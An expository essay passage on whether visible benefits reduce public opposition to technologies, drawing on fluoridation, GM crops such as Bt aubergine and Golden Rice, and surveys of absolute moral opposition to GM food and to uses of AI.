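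Fluoridation's supporters can no longer rely on the results from Grand Rapids. *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries* (Iheozor-Ejiofor et al., 2024) pooled the best available studies for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In studies from 1975 or earlier, fluoridation reduced the number of decayed, missing or filled baby teeth by about 2.1 per child. In later studies the reduction was about 0.24, and the margin of error included no effect.

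Fluoridation probably still prevents some tooth decay, but much less than it did when most of the American referendums took place. The likely reason is that fluoride toothpaste became common in the 1970s and now provides much of the same protection. The modern estimate of fluoridation's benefit is uncertain because it rests on only two studies, of about 2,900 children in total. It may also be a little low, because people in unfluoridated areas consume food and drink made with fluoridated water, which narrows the measured gap. A study of children in Cumbria, in north-west England, found decay in 17% of those with fluoridated water and 21% of those without, and this spillover could have reduced the difference.

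Evidence about risk has also changed. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body that assesses chemicals, concluded with "moderate confidence" that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water tend to have lower IQs. The recommended level in American water is 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the programme said it had too little data to judge whether that amount has an effect. Many of the studies it reviewed had weak designs, and most came from countries such as China and India, where natural fluoride levels can be high.

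This is not evidence that fluoridated water harms children, but it is not a reason to dismiss the worry. Regulators often want exposure to a chemical to be at most a tenth of the amount that seems to do harm. The gap here is about twofold, and some people drink far more water than average, including babies fed formula made with tap water. Opponents had been pointing out this variation for decades, but the old claims about communism and cancer had made it easy for experts to ignore this sort of question.

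In September 2024 Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an "unreasonable risk" to children's intelligence, though he said he had not found with certainty that the water was harmful. He ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to respond but let the agency choose how. The law he applied, the Toxic Substances Control Act, requires the court to judge the risk without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. The court therefore could not, as a sceptical voter could, weigh evidence of healthier teeth against the risk, however strong that evidence was.

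The objection about consent has also become stronger. When fluoridated water was the only practical way to protect most children's teeth, rejecting it left most children without that protection. Now that fluoride toothpaste is cheap, people who want fluoride can get most of the benefit without giving it to those who don't. Supporters reply that water reaches children whose parents don't buy toothpaste or don't make them use it. This argument is good in principle, but the Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether fluoridation reduces the difference in decay between rich and poor.

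### From local votes to state bans

In 2025 the dispute moved from towns to state governments. Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, in March, and Florida followed in May. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "forced medication". Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said that about half of his state had fluoridated water and half did not, and that he would have expected to see drastically different results if fluoridation mattered. Lowering the share of children with decay by four to ten percentage points would be worthwhile, but a governor would not notice a difference of that size from casual observation.

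The bans also overrode voters who had supported fluoridation. Brigham City had kept it by referendum less than two years earlier, and Pinellas County had restored it after the 2012 election. For decades supporters had done better with elected officials than at the ballot box, but in Utah and Florida it was officials who ended fluoridation.

The bans have not yet led to a national retreat. In *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, a December 2026 article in a conservative magazine that opposes fluoridation, Terrell complained that dental and public health groups had weakened or killed bills to restrict it. The court ruling may not survive either. Natural News' *Appeals court reversal on fluoride ruling faces rehearing challenge* (2026) reported that an appeals court overturned it in May 2026 because of procedural errors, and that campaigners asked the court in November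 to reconsider. Natural News has a long record of false health claims, but here it was reporting a defeat for its own side. A reversal on procedure would leave the scientific question open. The EPA is conducting its own review and has published a plan for assessing fluoride's toxicity, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*.

Towns can drop fluoride without new evidence or a referendum. A water system has to keep buying the chemical and replacing the equipment, and each shortage or large bill gives officials a reason to reconsider fluoridation. Davie County, North Carolina, stopped in August 2026 after conflict in the Middle East disrupted its supply (Blythe, 2026, *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems*). County officials also said that people should be able to choose whether to consume fluoride.

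## Genetically modified crops: who receives the benefit

The first GM crops gave a large benefit to farmers and seed companies but almost none that shoppers could notice, whereas fluoridation gives a small benefit to everyone on a water supply.

Two traits dominated after large-scale planting began in 1996. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), so the plant makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars and beetles when they eat it. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

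Farmers growing Bt crops could see higher incomes and lower insecticide use within a season. *Bt eggplant (Solanum melongena L.) in Bangladesh* cites estimates that between 1996 and 2015, Bt cotton added about $50 billion to farm incomes worldwide and Bt maize about $46 billion, while the two crops reduced insecticide use by about 355 million kilograms. These totals depend on assumptions about what farmers would otherwise have harvested and sprayed, but about 18 million farmers were growing GM crops by 2017. Seed companies gained by charging more. According to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, Bt maize seed in the Philippines costs roughly twice as much as conventional hybrid seed, but farmers still earn more because their productivity is about 30% higher (*The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026).

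Even if the maize was cheaper to grow, few shoppers would have noticed the saving, because grain is a small part of the price of most processed food. Anyone even slightly worried about the technique therefore had little reason to overlook that worry.

Shoppers did benefit from one early product, a tomato purée that two British supermarket chains sold from 1996. It was labelled as made from GM tomatoes and cost less than ordinary purée. The chains sold about 1.8 million cans. In August 1998, a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Sales fell, and the purée was gone from the shelves by the end of 1999. The lower price had been enough to sell GM food before the broadcast, but it did not keep people buying afterwards.

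### Medicines and food

Drug companies use the same basic methods as crop developers. Since 1982, people with diabetes have been able to inject human insulin made by modified bacteria instead of insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. The patients who take any risk from the drug also depend on it to stay alive.

In 1999 the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, polled about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries on seven uses of biotechnology. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* reports that medicines ranked near the top for usefulness and support, and food ranked last. Applications rated less useful were also rated riskier, as the affect heuristic predicts.

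Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) used the same survey in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* to argue that governments and companies had misread the opposition. Officials assumed that the benefits of GM food were obvious and that the public was exaggerating the risks. But in group discussions in ten countries, people kept asking what the point of GM food was when the shops were already full of good food. Gaskell and colleagues then sorted survey respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

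| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Of these, wanted it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits but no risks | 14% | 81% |
| Both benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Risks but no benefits | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

Among people who saw risks, support was 35 percentage points higher if they also saw benefits (52% against 17%). Among people who saw no benefits, support was only 10 points higher if they also saw no risks (27% against 17%). Reassurance about safety would therefore have done little to raise support in the largest group, people who saw risks but no benefits. Gaskell and colleagues pointed out that mobile phone use grew every year, despite frequent reports that the phones might damage the brain, because people found them useful.

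The 62% is less striking than it looks because the table covers only the 4,524 people who took a side on both questions. Like the correlations described earlier, these figures cannot establish that a lack of benefits caused the opposition. People who saw only risks also trusted the food industry and its regulators less and were more pessimistic about technology in general.

The American results in the same survey make this worry more serious. In the United States 69% called GM food useful, compared with 46% in Europe. Gaskell and colleagues took this as a reason for the difference in acceptance. Yet American shoppers had benefited no more from the first GM crops than Europeans had. Something other than experiencing a benefit, perhaps trust in regulators or general optimism about technology, must have led more Americans to consider GM food useful.

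Medicines differ from food in more than who benefits. The bacteria stay in a sealed tank, a doctor prescribes the drug, and a sick person has fewer alternatives than a shopper. The benefit to patients also did not remove every obstacle. In 1989 a German court stopped the drug company Hoechst from starting up an insulin plant that used modified bacteria, and production began only in 1998. Meanwhile, German patients were using imported insulin of the same kind.

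### What people say and what they buy

Surveys ask people to judge GM food in general, but two sets of experiments tested how people responded to real food when money was at stake.

*United States and European Consumer Demand for Genetically Modified Food in an Experimental Market* (Lusk, 2004) reports auctions held in 2002 with 166 household shoppers in three American cities, 108 in Reading, England, and 98 in Grenoble, France. Each shopper received a cookie with no GM ingredients and named the smallest payment they would accept to swap it for an otherwise identical GM one. The five lowest bidders swapped cookies and each received the fifth-lowest bid. Everyone then had to eat the cookie they held.

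| Payment demanded | United States | England | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 25 cents | over 65% | 37% | 27% |
| More than $2 | 9% | 16% | 52% |

In each country, some people hardly cared and others cared a great deal. Lusk describes those who wanted more than $2 as adamantly opposed, though they had shown only that their price was high. The French figures come from a single city, so they may not represent the whole country.

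The GM cookie had no advantage over the other one. A related paper, *Effect of Information about benefits of biotechnology on consumer acceptance* (Lusk, House and colleagues, 2004), tested how reading about benefits to health, the environment or poor countries affected shoppers. Each kind of information lowered the payment they demanded, but the amount varied with the place and the benefit, and shoppers' earlier attitudes affected how they responded. The shoppers only read about these benefits and had no chance to observe them.

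John Knight and colleagues in New Zealand tested whether shoppers would buy genetically modified fruit if it offered a benefit they might want for themselves. They set up roadside stalls in New Zealand, Sweden, Germany, France, Belgium and Britain, and sold cherries, strawberries or grapes under three labels: organic, low-residue, and "100% spray-free, genetically modified". All the fruit was the same ordinary local or imported produce. The researchers changed the prices after every 50 customers to estimate how each label would sell at different prices. Just before paying, customers learned that they were in an experiment and could buy the fruit at the lowest price on display.

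*GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice* (Scitizen, 2007), Knight's own summary of the research, reports that organic fruit sold best in every country when prices were equal, based on 2,736 customers. A reader of the original paper objected in a comment that the summary left out GM fruit's apparent last place in all six countries. When organic fruit cost 15% more than the usual price and GM fruit 15% less, GM fruit sold best in New Zealand, Sweden and Germany and took at least 30% of sales in France and Britain. It did poorly only in Belgium.

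In three of the countries, the team also gave other people a paper questionnaire with photographs of the fruit and the same labels and prices. The table gives the estimated share choosing GM fruit when it was discounted and organic fruit cost extra.

| Country | At the stall | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 60% | 30% |
| Sweden | 43% | 31% |
| Germany | 36% | 12% |

Knight and colleagues think people filling in a questionnaire gave the answer they expected others to approve of. They inferred this and did not measure it, according to The Fish Site's *Consumers More Likely to Choose GM if Benefits Clear*. Wanting approval is not a complete explanation, because stall customers also chose in front of a seller. A questionnaire may also lead people to think about GM food as a public issue, while someone buying cherries is thinking about the fruit. Some shoppers probably never read the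 label closely, though they would have read the same words on a form.

The stalls measured what people bought, and a person who buys cheap GM cherries may still want the government to ban GM crops. Most Europeans also never got to choose, because large supermarket chains had agreed to stop selling GM food. Lusk suggests that the chains feared protests by campaigners. A few angry customers can persuade a retailer not to stock a product, even if many others would have bought it.

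### Cotton and aubergine in India and Bangladesh

Indian farmers saw Bt cotton work before it was legal. In 2001 caterpillars ruined much of the cotton in the state of Gujarat, but some fields stayed healthy, and officials discovered that they contained an unapproved Bt variety. The national government ordered the crop destroyed, and farmers resisted. In March 2002 the government approved Bt cotton, and within about twelve years it covered more than 90% of India's cotton land. This is as close as any GM crop has come to changing the law by visibly working, though the government was already considering approval and the Gujarat fields may only have hastened it.

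Bt cotton benefited Indian farmers, at least at first. Kathage and Qaim (2012) followed about 530 Indian farm households between 2002 and 2008 and found that the crop raised yields by 24% and profits by 50%. The pink bollworm, a major cotton pest, later evolved resistance, and Kranthi and Stone (2020) argue that farmers ended up spending more on insecticide than they had before Bt cotton arrived.

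Success with cotton did not carry over to food. The Indian seed company Mahyco used a similar gene to protect aubergine (brinjal or eggplant) from a caterpillar that tunnels into the fruit. India's regulator cleared the crop in 2009, but the environment minister halted it in February 2010 after public hearings in seven cities. *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024) attributes the decision to serious health concerns from field trials. The minister's own reasons were that scientists disagreed, the public and several state governments were opposed, and there was no urgent need for the crop. India had eight years of experience with Bt cotton by then, but cotton is grown mainly for fibre, not food.

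Bangladesh approved the same modification in 2013. Its farmers had a strong motive to try it. The caterpillar destroys 30–60% of the crop even with frequent spraying, and growers typically spray more than 80 times in a season of four or five months, according to *Impact of Bt Brinjal Cultivation in the Market Value Chain*.

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) then ran a randomised trial, which is rare in this field. It randomly assigned villages in four north-western districts to grow either Bt aubergine or a conventional variety. *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Bt crop raised yields by 51% and cut spending on pesticides by 37.5%. An earlier IFPRI summary put the yield gain at 42% and found that people in households growing the crop reported 10% fewer symptoms of pesticide exposure. Random assignment makes the yield result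 convincing, but the health result is weaker because the symptoms were self-reported and farmers may have known which crop they had.

*Transgenic and genome-edited fruits* reports that the government began with 20 farmers in 2014 and that 20,695 were growing Bt aubergine by 2018. The farmers got the seed free or nearly free, so the increase partly reflects a subsidy. In 2018 Bt varieties still covered only about 3,000 of the country's 51,000 hectares of aubergine, or 6%.

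*Biosafety Measures, Socio-Economic Impacts and Challenges of Bt-brinjal Cultivation in Bangladesh* reports a survey in which 97% of farmers said Bt aubergines had reduced pesticide use and 96% considered them safe to eat. Without a survey from before the crop's release, these figures cannot show that anyone's opinion changed. The benefit to shoppers is less clear. They probably ate less insecticide but could not see that. In the survey, 59% of farmers thought the crop had lowered aubergine prices, but *Transgenic and genome-edited fruits* reports that Bt aubergines sold for 10% more because of their quality.

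The trial results came years after both countries had made their legal decisions. India kept its ban while farmers across the border harvested the crop, so a successful demonstration was not enough to make India reconsider.

### Papaya in Hawaii

Hawaii's papaya growers had a more obvious need. A virus reached Puna, the district that grew nearly all of the state's papaya, in 1992, and the harvest there roughly halved in six years. Researchers at public institutions developed a resistant GM variety called Rainbow, and growers received the first seeds free in 1998. Healthy Rainbow trees stood next to dying conventional ones, so the benefit was easy to see. Within about a decade Rainbow covered three quarters of the state's papaya land.

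In 2013 the council of Hawaii County, which includes Puna, voted to ban the open-air growing of GM crops but exempted papaya. The exemption suggests that seeing a benefit can change the law, although it may have mattered more that papaya growers were organised and would have lost their farms. Their success did not help other GM crops, which the ban still covered. A federal judge struck down the ban in 2014 because crop regulation belonged to the state, so those crops stayed legal on the island for reasons unrelated to their benefits.

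Some growers stood to lose from Rainbow. Organic farmers worried about pollen from GM trees, and Japan, an important customer, did not approve the fruit until 2011. But conventional growers also gained, because large areas of resistant trees left fewer sources of the virus.

### Golden Rice in the Philippines

If a lack of consumer benefits were the main reason for resistance to genetically modified crops, Golden Rice should have met less of it. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind and kill children, and poor families are most at risk. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, developed the local variety. According to PhilRice, the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow and sell the rice in July 2021.

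MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, went to court with Greenpeace Southeast Asia in October 2022. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both Golden Rice and Bt aubergine. Jane Bautista reported in the *Inquirer* that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the order was still in force in December 2025, while the Supreme Court reviewed it. Bohol, Mindoro, Benguet and Negros Occidental also have local bans on growing GM crops.

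The court stopped Golden Rice before anyone could find out whether it delivered its main promised benefit, better health for Filipino children, so the case provides no evidence of how people would have reacted to a success. The case illustrates how a legal test that requires full certainty about safety can keep a benefit from ever being demonstrated. No amount of field data gives that certainty, and measuring the rice's effect on health requires planting it widely, which requires the permit that the court took away.

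GM maize has spread in the same country, from about 11,000 hectares more than two decades ago to 741,000 in early 2025. Consumer benefits don't seem to explain this, since the maize has none that a shopper would notice, while Golden Rice was designed for the people who eat it. But farmers could buy the maize seed, profit from it and buy more the next year. Golden Rice had no comparable group who already depended on it when opponents went to court.

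The dispute has moved on to another nutritious rice, a GM variety with extra iron and zinc that the Philippines approved for commercial growing in April 2026. It could supply 30–50% of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. MASIPAG asked the government to suspend it. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), the group argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and falling real wages, and that company-owned seeds would trap small farmers in debt. The point about company ownership fits this rice badly, because two public research institutes developed it. The argument about poverty is stronger, because a family that could afford vegetables and meat would need special rice less.

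In the autumn of 2026, two supporters of the technology, ISAAA and the industry group CropLife Philippines, took members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, to see a seed plant. Judges may learn from such a visit, but it is unlikely to reassure people who already suspect that companies control the technology.

### Opinion and law after decades of use

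Approval of genetically modified crops has not generally risen with long use. *Public perceptions of agri-food applications of genetic modification*, the meta-analysis by Frewer and colleagues described earlier, found that perceived benefit and perceived risk both increased over time. It also found more moral concern in North America and Asia than in Europe, so moral objections are a poor explanation for Europe's greater resistance.

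In the United States, GM varieties make up more than 90% of the maize and soya. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 51% in 2019, although Americans had been eating it for over twenty years and the National Academies had published their reassuring report in 2016. Most of them had not chosen to eat it, and the products often had no label that mentioned it, so a person who has eaten GM maize for years without harm may not know it. The fact that people eat GM food is therefore almost no evidence that they accept it.

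Europe's reputation for hostility may be somewhat exaggerated. HortiDaily's *EU consumers less negative about GMOs than previously believed* describes an analysis of more than 1,600 questions from 241 studies, which found that pollsters asked slightly different questions in Europe than elsewhere. That could account for some of the gap in the answers, but it would not explain the French bids in the cookie auctions, where everyone faced the same choice.

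European law has changed more than public opinion has. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants, in which scientists alter the plant's own DNA at chosen points, fell under the same strict rules as GM crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. The deal requires a label on the seeds of these plants but not on the food made from them. Other edited plants stay under the GM rules, and governments can still ban farmers from growing them.

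The deal denies the exemption to plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to make a known insecticide. Those two traits made money for farmers and seed companies in the 1990s but gave shoppers no visible benefit. Supporters of the reform talked mainly about resistance to drought and disease, and less need for pesticides. Hardly any European farmer had grown a gene-edited crop, so lawmakers were acting on promised benefits and on worry about falling behind other countries.

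### Winners and losers

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma treated cases like these as contests over who gains and who loses. He argued that people resist a technology when they expect to lose income, power or a way of life, and seldom just because it is new. They often express this fear as a worry about safety. American dairy farmers, for instance, attacked margarine as unhealthy and unnatural, and persuaded Congress to tax it in 1886. On this view, a demonstrated benefit reduces resistance only among the people who receive it, and may increase resistance among their competitors.

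Several of the cases fit the idea that people accept a technology when they benefit from it themselves. Farmers took up GM cotton, maize and papaya that made them money, patients took insulin, and Hawaii County exempted the one GM crop that many of its residents depended on for their living. Aubergine fits less well, because the same modification offered much the same gains to the same kinds of people in India and Bangladesh, yet the two governments made opposite decisions. Which minister was in charge, and how many others could block the crop, probably mattered more than who benefited.

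Golden Rice is the hardest case for a narrow version of Juma's account that counts only money and health. It was meant to help poor children, and it is difficult to name anyone who would have lost much income. A broader version can include MASIPAG's fear of losing control over seeds and farming. But if any objection can count as a fear of loss, the theory fits every case and so can't predict which technologies people will resist.

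One way round this problem is to measure people's views on power in farming separately from their views on the technology. Nawaz and Satterfield (2022), in *Climate solution or corporate co-optation*, did this in an online survey of 1,478 people in the United States and Canada. They asked about corporate power and about the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops, fertiliser and pesticides to poorer countries from the 1940s to the 1970s. They then offered trade-offs, such as less pesticide in exchange for more gene editing, and let people decline to choose.

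People critical of industrial farming were the most likely to reject gene editing outright. Those who saw climate change as urgent were more open to crops that would help farming adapt to it. The survey cannot show what caused these views, and some people refuse modified food on moral grounds that have little to do with companies. Still, it supports the broader version of Juma's claim, which its results could have contradicted. It also suggests that the advice to simply offer shoppers a better product has limits, because someone who objects to a few companies controlling the food supply has no reason to change their mind when those companies sell a healthier tomato.

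## Opposition that does not depend on benefits

Many opponents of genetically modified food say that no benefit, however large, would make it acceptable. If they mean this literally, demonstrated benefits cannot win them over.

### A question about benefits of any size

Researchers identify these people by asking whether a practice "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". If someone opposes the practice and agrees with this statement, their opposition is consequence-insensitive. Under the threshold rule described earlier, their threshold is infinite.

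The statement comes from research on protected values, which *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines as values that people refuse to trade off against other things, especially money. Such values don't necessarily reflect ignorance or confusion. For example, many people would ban the sale of human organs even if a market in them left people better off on average.

The psychologists Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that an infinite threshold is even coherent. Someone who gave infinite weight to preventing GM food would have to sacrifice everything else for the slightest reduction in it, and nobody does that. Baron and Spranca's theory avoids this problem. They proposed that protected values come from rules about actions, such as a rule against killing, and that people care about taking part in a wrong as well as about its results. A person can always obey a rule against an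 action by not doing it, which doesn't require sacrificing everything else.

If opposition comes from a rule of this kind, people should also agree that allowing a little of the practice is as wrong as allowing a lot, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it. Surveys often include both statements to check this.

### How many opponents of GM food say "never"

*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports an online survey from the summer of 2013. The sample matched the American population on age, gender and income, and 803 people remained after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves. Of these, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and 71% of the opponents said it should be prohibited whatever the benefits and risks.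 These 366 people made up 46% of the sample. A habit of agreeing with everything can't explain the result, because the researchers excluded anyone who also agreed with "I do not oppose this".

Inbar, Scott and Rozin asked 1,599 people in three countries the same question in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025). The last column of the table gives their published results. The other columns come from slides they presented in 2019, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*.

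| Country | Do not oppose | Oppose, depending on consequences | Oppose whatever the consequences | Consequence-insensitive share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

The slides and the article agree so closely that they probably describe the same survey, which would make the data at least seven years old. Total opposition among Americans was almost the same as in 2013, even though they had been eating GM food for several more years.

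Compared with other opponents, consequence-insensitive opponents were also less willing to eat GM food, more in favour of restricting it and more willing to take part in activism against it.

These shares are high enough to raise doubts about the survey question. Scott and colleagues also asked about fishing that kills dolphins, and 77% of its opponents said it should be prohibited whatever the benefits. Both practices may violate protected values, but some people may agree with the statement simply because it is the strongest objection available.

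A German study gives more reason to suspect this. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) questioned 636 people, of whom 484 opposed GM crops for food and 152 supported them. Opponents read three statements based on the American ones, and supporters read reversed versions, including one that GM crops should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of their three statements and supporters with 1.42 of theirs. The gap remained between opponents and supporters who held their views equally strongly.

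Opponents were more absolute, but supporters still agreed with almost half of the absolute statements put to them. It seems unlikely that many supporters would actually allow a food that was very dangerous and nearly useless, so people probably agree with such statements partly to show which side they are on.

Jauernig and colleagues also asked whether people would give five euros to a group that campaigned for their side. Among opponents, 34.7% said yes, compared with 24.3% of supporters, though no one actually had to pay. Opponents were also more confident than supporters that their groups' campaigns worked, which may explain some of the difference.

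Respondents also judged whether it was acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. About two thirds of opponents (66.5%) said it was, compared with 78.9% of supporters. The gap fits the theory that opponents rely more on rules about actions. But most opponents still accepted one death to prevent five, so most opponents of GM food are evidently willing to weigh consequences when the subject is something else.

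### Disgust or worry

Scott and colleagues thought that disgust caused much of the opposition. They asked people to imagine someone eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk and to rate their own disgust from 1 to 9. Opponents whose view did not depend on the consequences averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and people who did not oppose GM food 2.6. If disgust drives the opposition, evidence about harvests or vitamins is unlikely to reduce it much.

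Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after Scott and colleagues adjusted for perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust. But perceived risk was a much stronger predictor (a standardised coefficient of 0.55, compared with 0.12 for disgust), and perceived benefit made no clear difference. This seems to conflict with the European survey in the previous section, where people who saw benefits in GM food were much more likely to support it. The adjustment may explain some of the conflict. If seeing a benefit makes a technology seem safer, as the experiments on the affect heuristic suggest, holding perceived risk constant hides part of the benefit's effect.

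Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) argued in *Measurement is the core disgust problem* that Scott and colleagues had mostly measured general dislike, since people often call something disgusting when they merely disapprove of it. In the group's earlier work, people who rated unpleasant situations as more "disgusting" were somewhat more opposed to GM food (a correlation of 0.25). But opposition was almost unrelated to how strongly those situations made people feel sick, gag or lose their appetite.

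Cusimano and colleagues then asked 922 people about genetically engineering plants and animals for food. Of the opponents, 74% were consequence-insensitive, close to the earlier American result. The researchers randomly varied how people could describe their reaction, and this made a large difference.

| How people could answer | Consequence-insensitive opponents who expressed disgust |
|---|---|
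| Choose "angry" or "disgusted" | 73% |
| Choose one of 12 feelings | 7% |
| Write freely | 4% |

When they had 12 options, 27% of these opponents chose "suspicious" and 22% chose "worried". The list offered "grossed out" instead of "disgusted", which may have lowered the figure for disgust, but hardly anyone mentioned disgust when answering in their own words either. Asking people to choose between anger and disgust exaggerated how many felt disgusted.

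The free answers also suggest that some of these opponents may care about consequences. Among the consequence-insensitive opponents, 60% wrote only about harm and risk, even though they had just said that the practice should be banned however minor its risks. Their answers fit two explanations. They may have rejected the question's premise that the risks could be minor, in which case convincing evidence of safety might still sway them. Or they may have objected on moral grounds first and then cited harm because it seemed a respectable reason.

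### What else the answer could mean

Hicks (2016) objected in *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* that the question measures something narrower than indifference to evidence. A person may oppose GM food because shops do not label it, because large companies take the benefits while others bear the risks, or because industry controls the decisions. None of these objections depends on the total benefit or risk, so someone who holds one could sincerely agree that GM food should be prohibited regardless of both. Yet they might drop their opposition if the law required labels or if small farmers owned the seed.

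Nawaz and Satterfield note that people who refuse to choose when a survey offers them a trade-off may find the question itself repugnant. In that case, their refusal does not show that they lack information about the benefits.

Hicks is right that a person can ignore benefits and still respond to evidence about something else. But for demonstrated benefits, his interpretation leads to much the same prediction as Scott and colleagues' does, because a larger harvest does not change whether food is labeled or who owns the seed.

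He also objected that Scott and colleagues had looked for absolute views only among opponents. The German study later addressed this by questioning both supporters and opponents, and found absolute views among some people in each group.

### Whether people hold to "never"

Scott and colleagues tested how firm these views were in a pilot study of 355 online workers. Some rated ten arguments for GM food before answering the question about prohibition, and the others rated them afterwards. Two of the arguments were that GM crops could prevent blindness and help to end hunger. Of those who rated the arguments first, 29% were absolute moral opponents, compared with 35% of those who rated them afterwards.

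Scott and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no reliable effect. But the groups were so small that the margin of error runs from a rise of about 4 percentage points to a fall of about 16, so the study could not rule out that the arguments nearly halved absolute opposition.

Their 2019 slides report a more encouraging test of four kinds of counter-argument. The table gives the share of consequence-insensitive opponents who changed their minds.

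| Counter-argument | Changed their minds |
|---|---|
| About playing God | 9% |
| About safety | 15% |
| About naturalness | 18% |
| Moral | 31% |

Moral arguments were twice as effective as safety arguments, as we'd expect if the objection was moral. Still, 15% gave up their position after a safety argument, even though they had said it did not depend on risk. The slides don't include group sizes or a result for people who read no argument, so some of those who changed position may have just answered differently the second time, as Graham found with other beliefs. Even in the best case, about two thirds kept their position.

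Research on other protected values also suggests that people who say they would never accept a trade-off can often be persuaded to. In *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) challenged people who had said, for example, that no economic gain could justify clearing an old forest. According to Scott and colleagues, this work showed that people will set a protected value aside for a strong enough argument. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* tested whether people with protected values ignore the size of the consequences. One way of asking about their preferences reproduced the earlier finding that they do, but another did not.

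Shoppers may be more flexible than survey respondents. In Inbar and colleagues' French sample, all but 15% of people wanted GM food banned whatever its benefits. Yet in the roadside experiment described in the previous section, fruit labelled as GM made up at least 30% of French sales when it was the cheapest on the stall. If the customers had resembled the survey sample, at least half of those who bought the GM fruit would have been people who wanted GM food banned whatever its benefits. This comparison is very rough, because the stall was in one place and the sales happened more than a decade before the slides appeared.

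These people could buy the fruit and still be sincere about the ban. Baron and Leshner accept that people break their protected values in everyday life, but argue that the values still matter for policy.

### Moral opposition to AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues first released in 2025 and since extended, asks the same question about several uses of AI. In nationally representative American samples, between 6% and 44% of people opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said that AI should be prohibited whatever its benefits and risks, that the amount of use made no difference, and that it would be wrong even where everyone accepted it. In an early version of the study, most opponents held this view for three of the four uses, namely AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI.

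If just over half of the opponents of each use were consequence-insensitive, that group would make up about 3% to 22% of Americans, depending on the use. The true shares could be higher, since "most" may mean far more than half. But even if every opponent of the least popular use were consequence-insensitive, they would make up 44% of Americans, below the 53% that Inbar and colleagues found for GM food in the United States.

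People who opposed one use of AI on moral grounds tended to oppose the others too. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that one underlying factor accounted for the answers better than separate factors for each use. They interpret this as a general moral feeling about AI, which people then justify with practical arguments. The pattern is consistent with their interpretation, but a general distrust of technology companies could also lead someone to object to both AI art and AI lawyers. A statistical model of answers given at one time can't show whether the moral feeling came before the practical arguments.

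Their last study tested behaviour. The researchers contacted participants again 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. For each standard deviation by which a person's earlier moralization score was higher, they used AI 42% less. (A standard deviation is a measure of how far people typically differ from the average.)

This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave something up by refusing. The long gap also makes it unlikely that they were just trying to be consistent with what they had said before. This evidence does not prove that moral views caused the refusal, since people who had little experience of AI or doubted its accuracy may have both objected to it more on moral grounds and used it less.

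Moral opposition to AI seems to reduce use a great deal without always ending it, much as some opponents of GM food probably still buy it. If each further standard deviation of opposition reduced use by the same proportion, someone two standard deviations above the average would still use AI about a third as much as an average person (0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34).

Whether a flat refusal of AI is reasonable is a separate question. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that it could be reasonable but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to see things as moral issues.

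People who support an AI system may also turn against it under certain conditions. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked people whether developers should build various AI systems and what would change their minds. One participant supported an AI lifestyle coach but would oppose it if it "caused harm to even one person". Another would turn against an AI primary school teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. Someone with the first view could withdraw their support after a system harmed one person, even if it had benefited thousands.

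### Support for automation if AI were better

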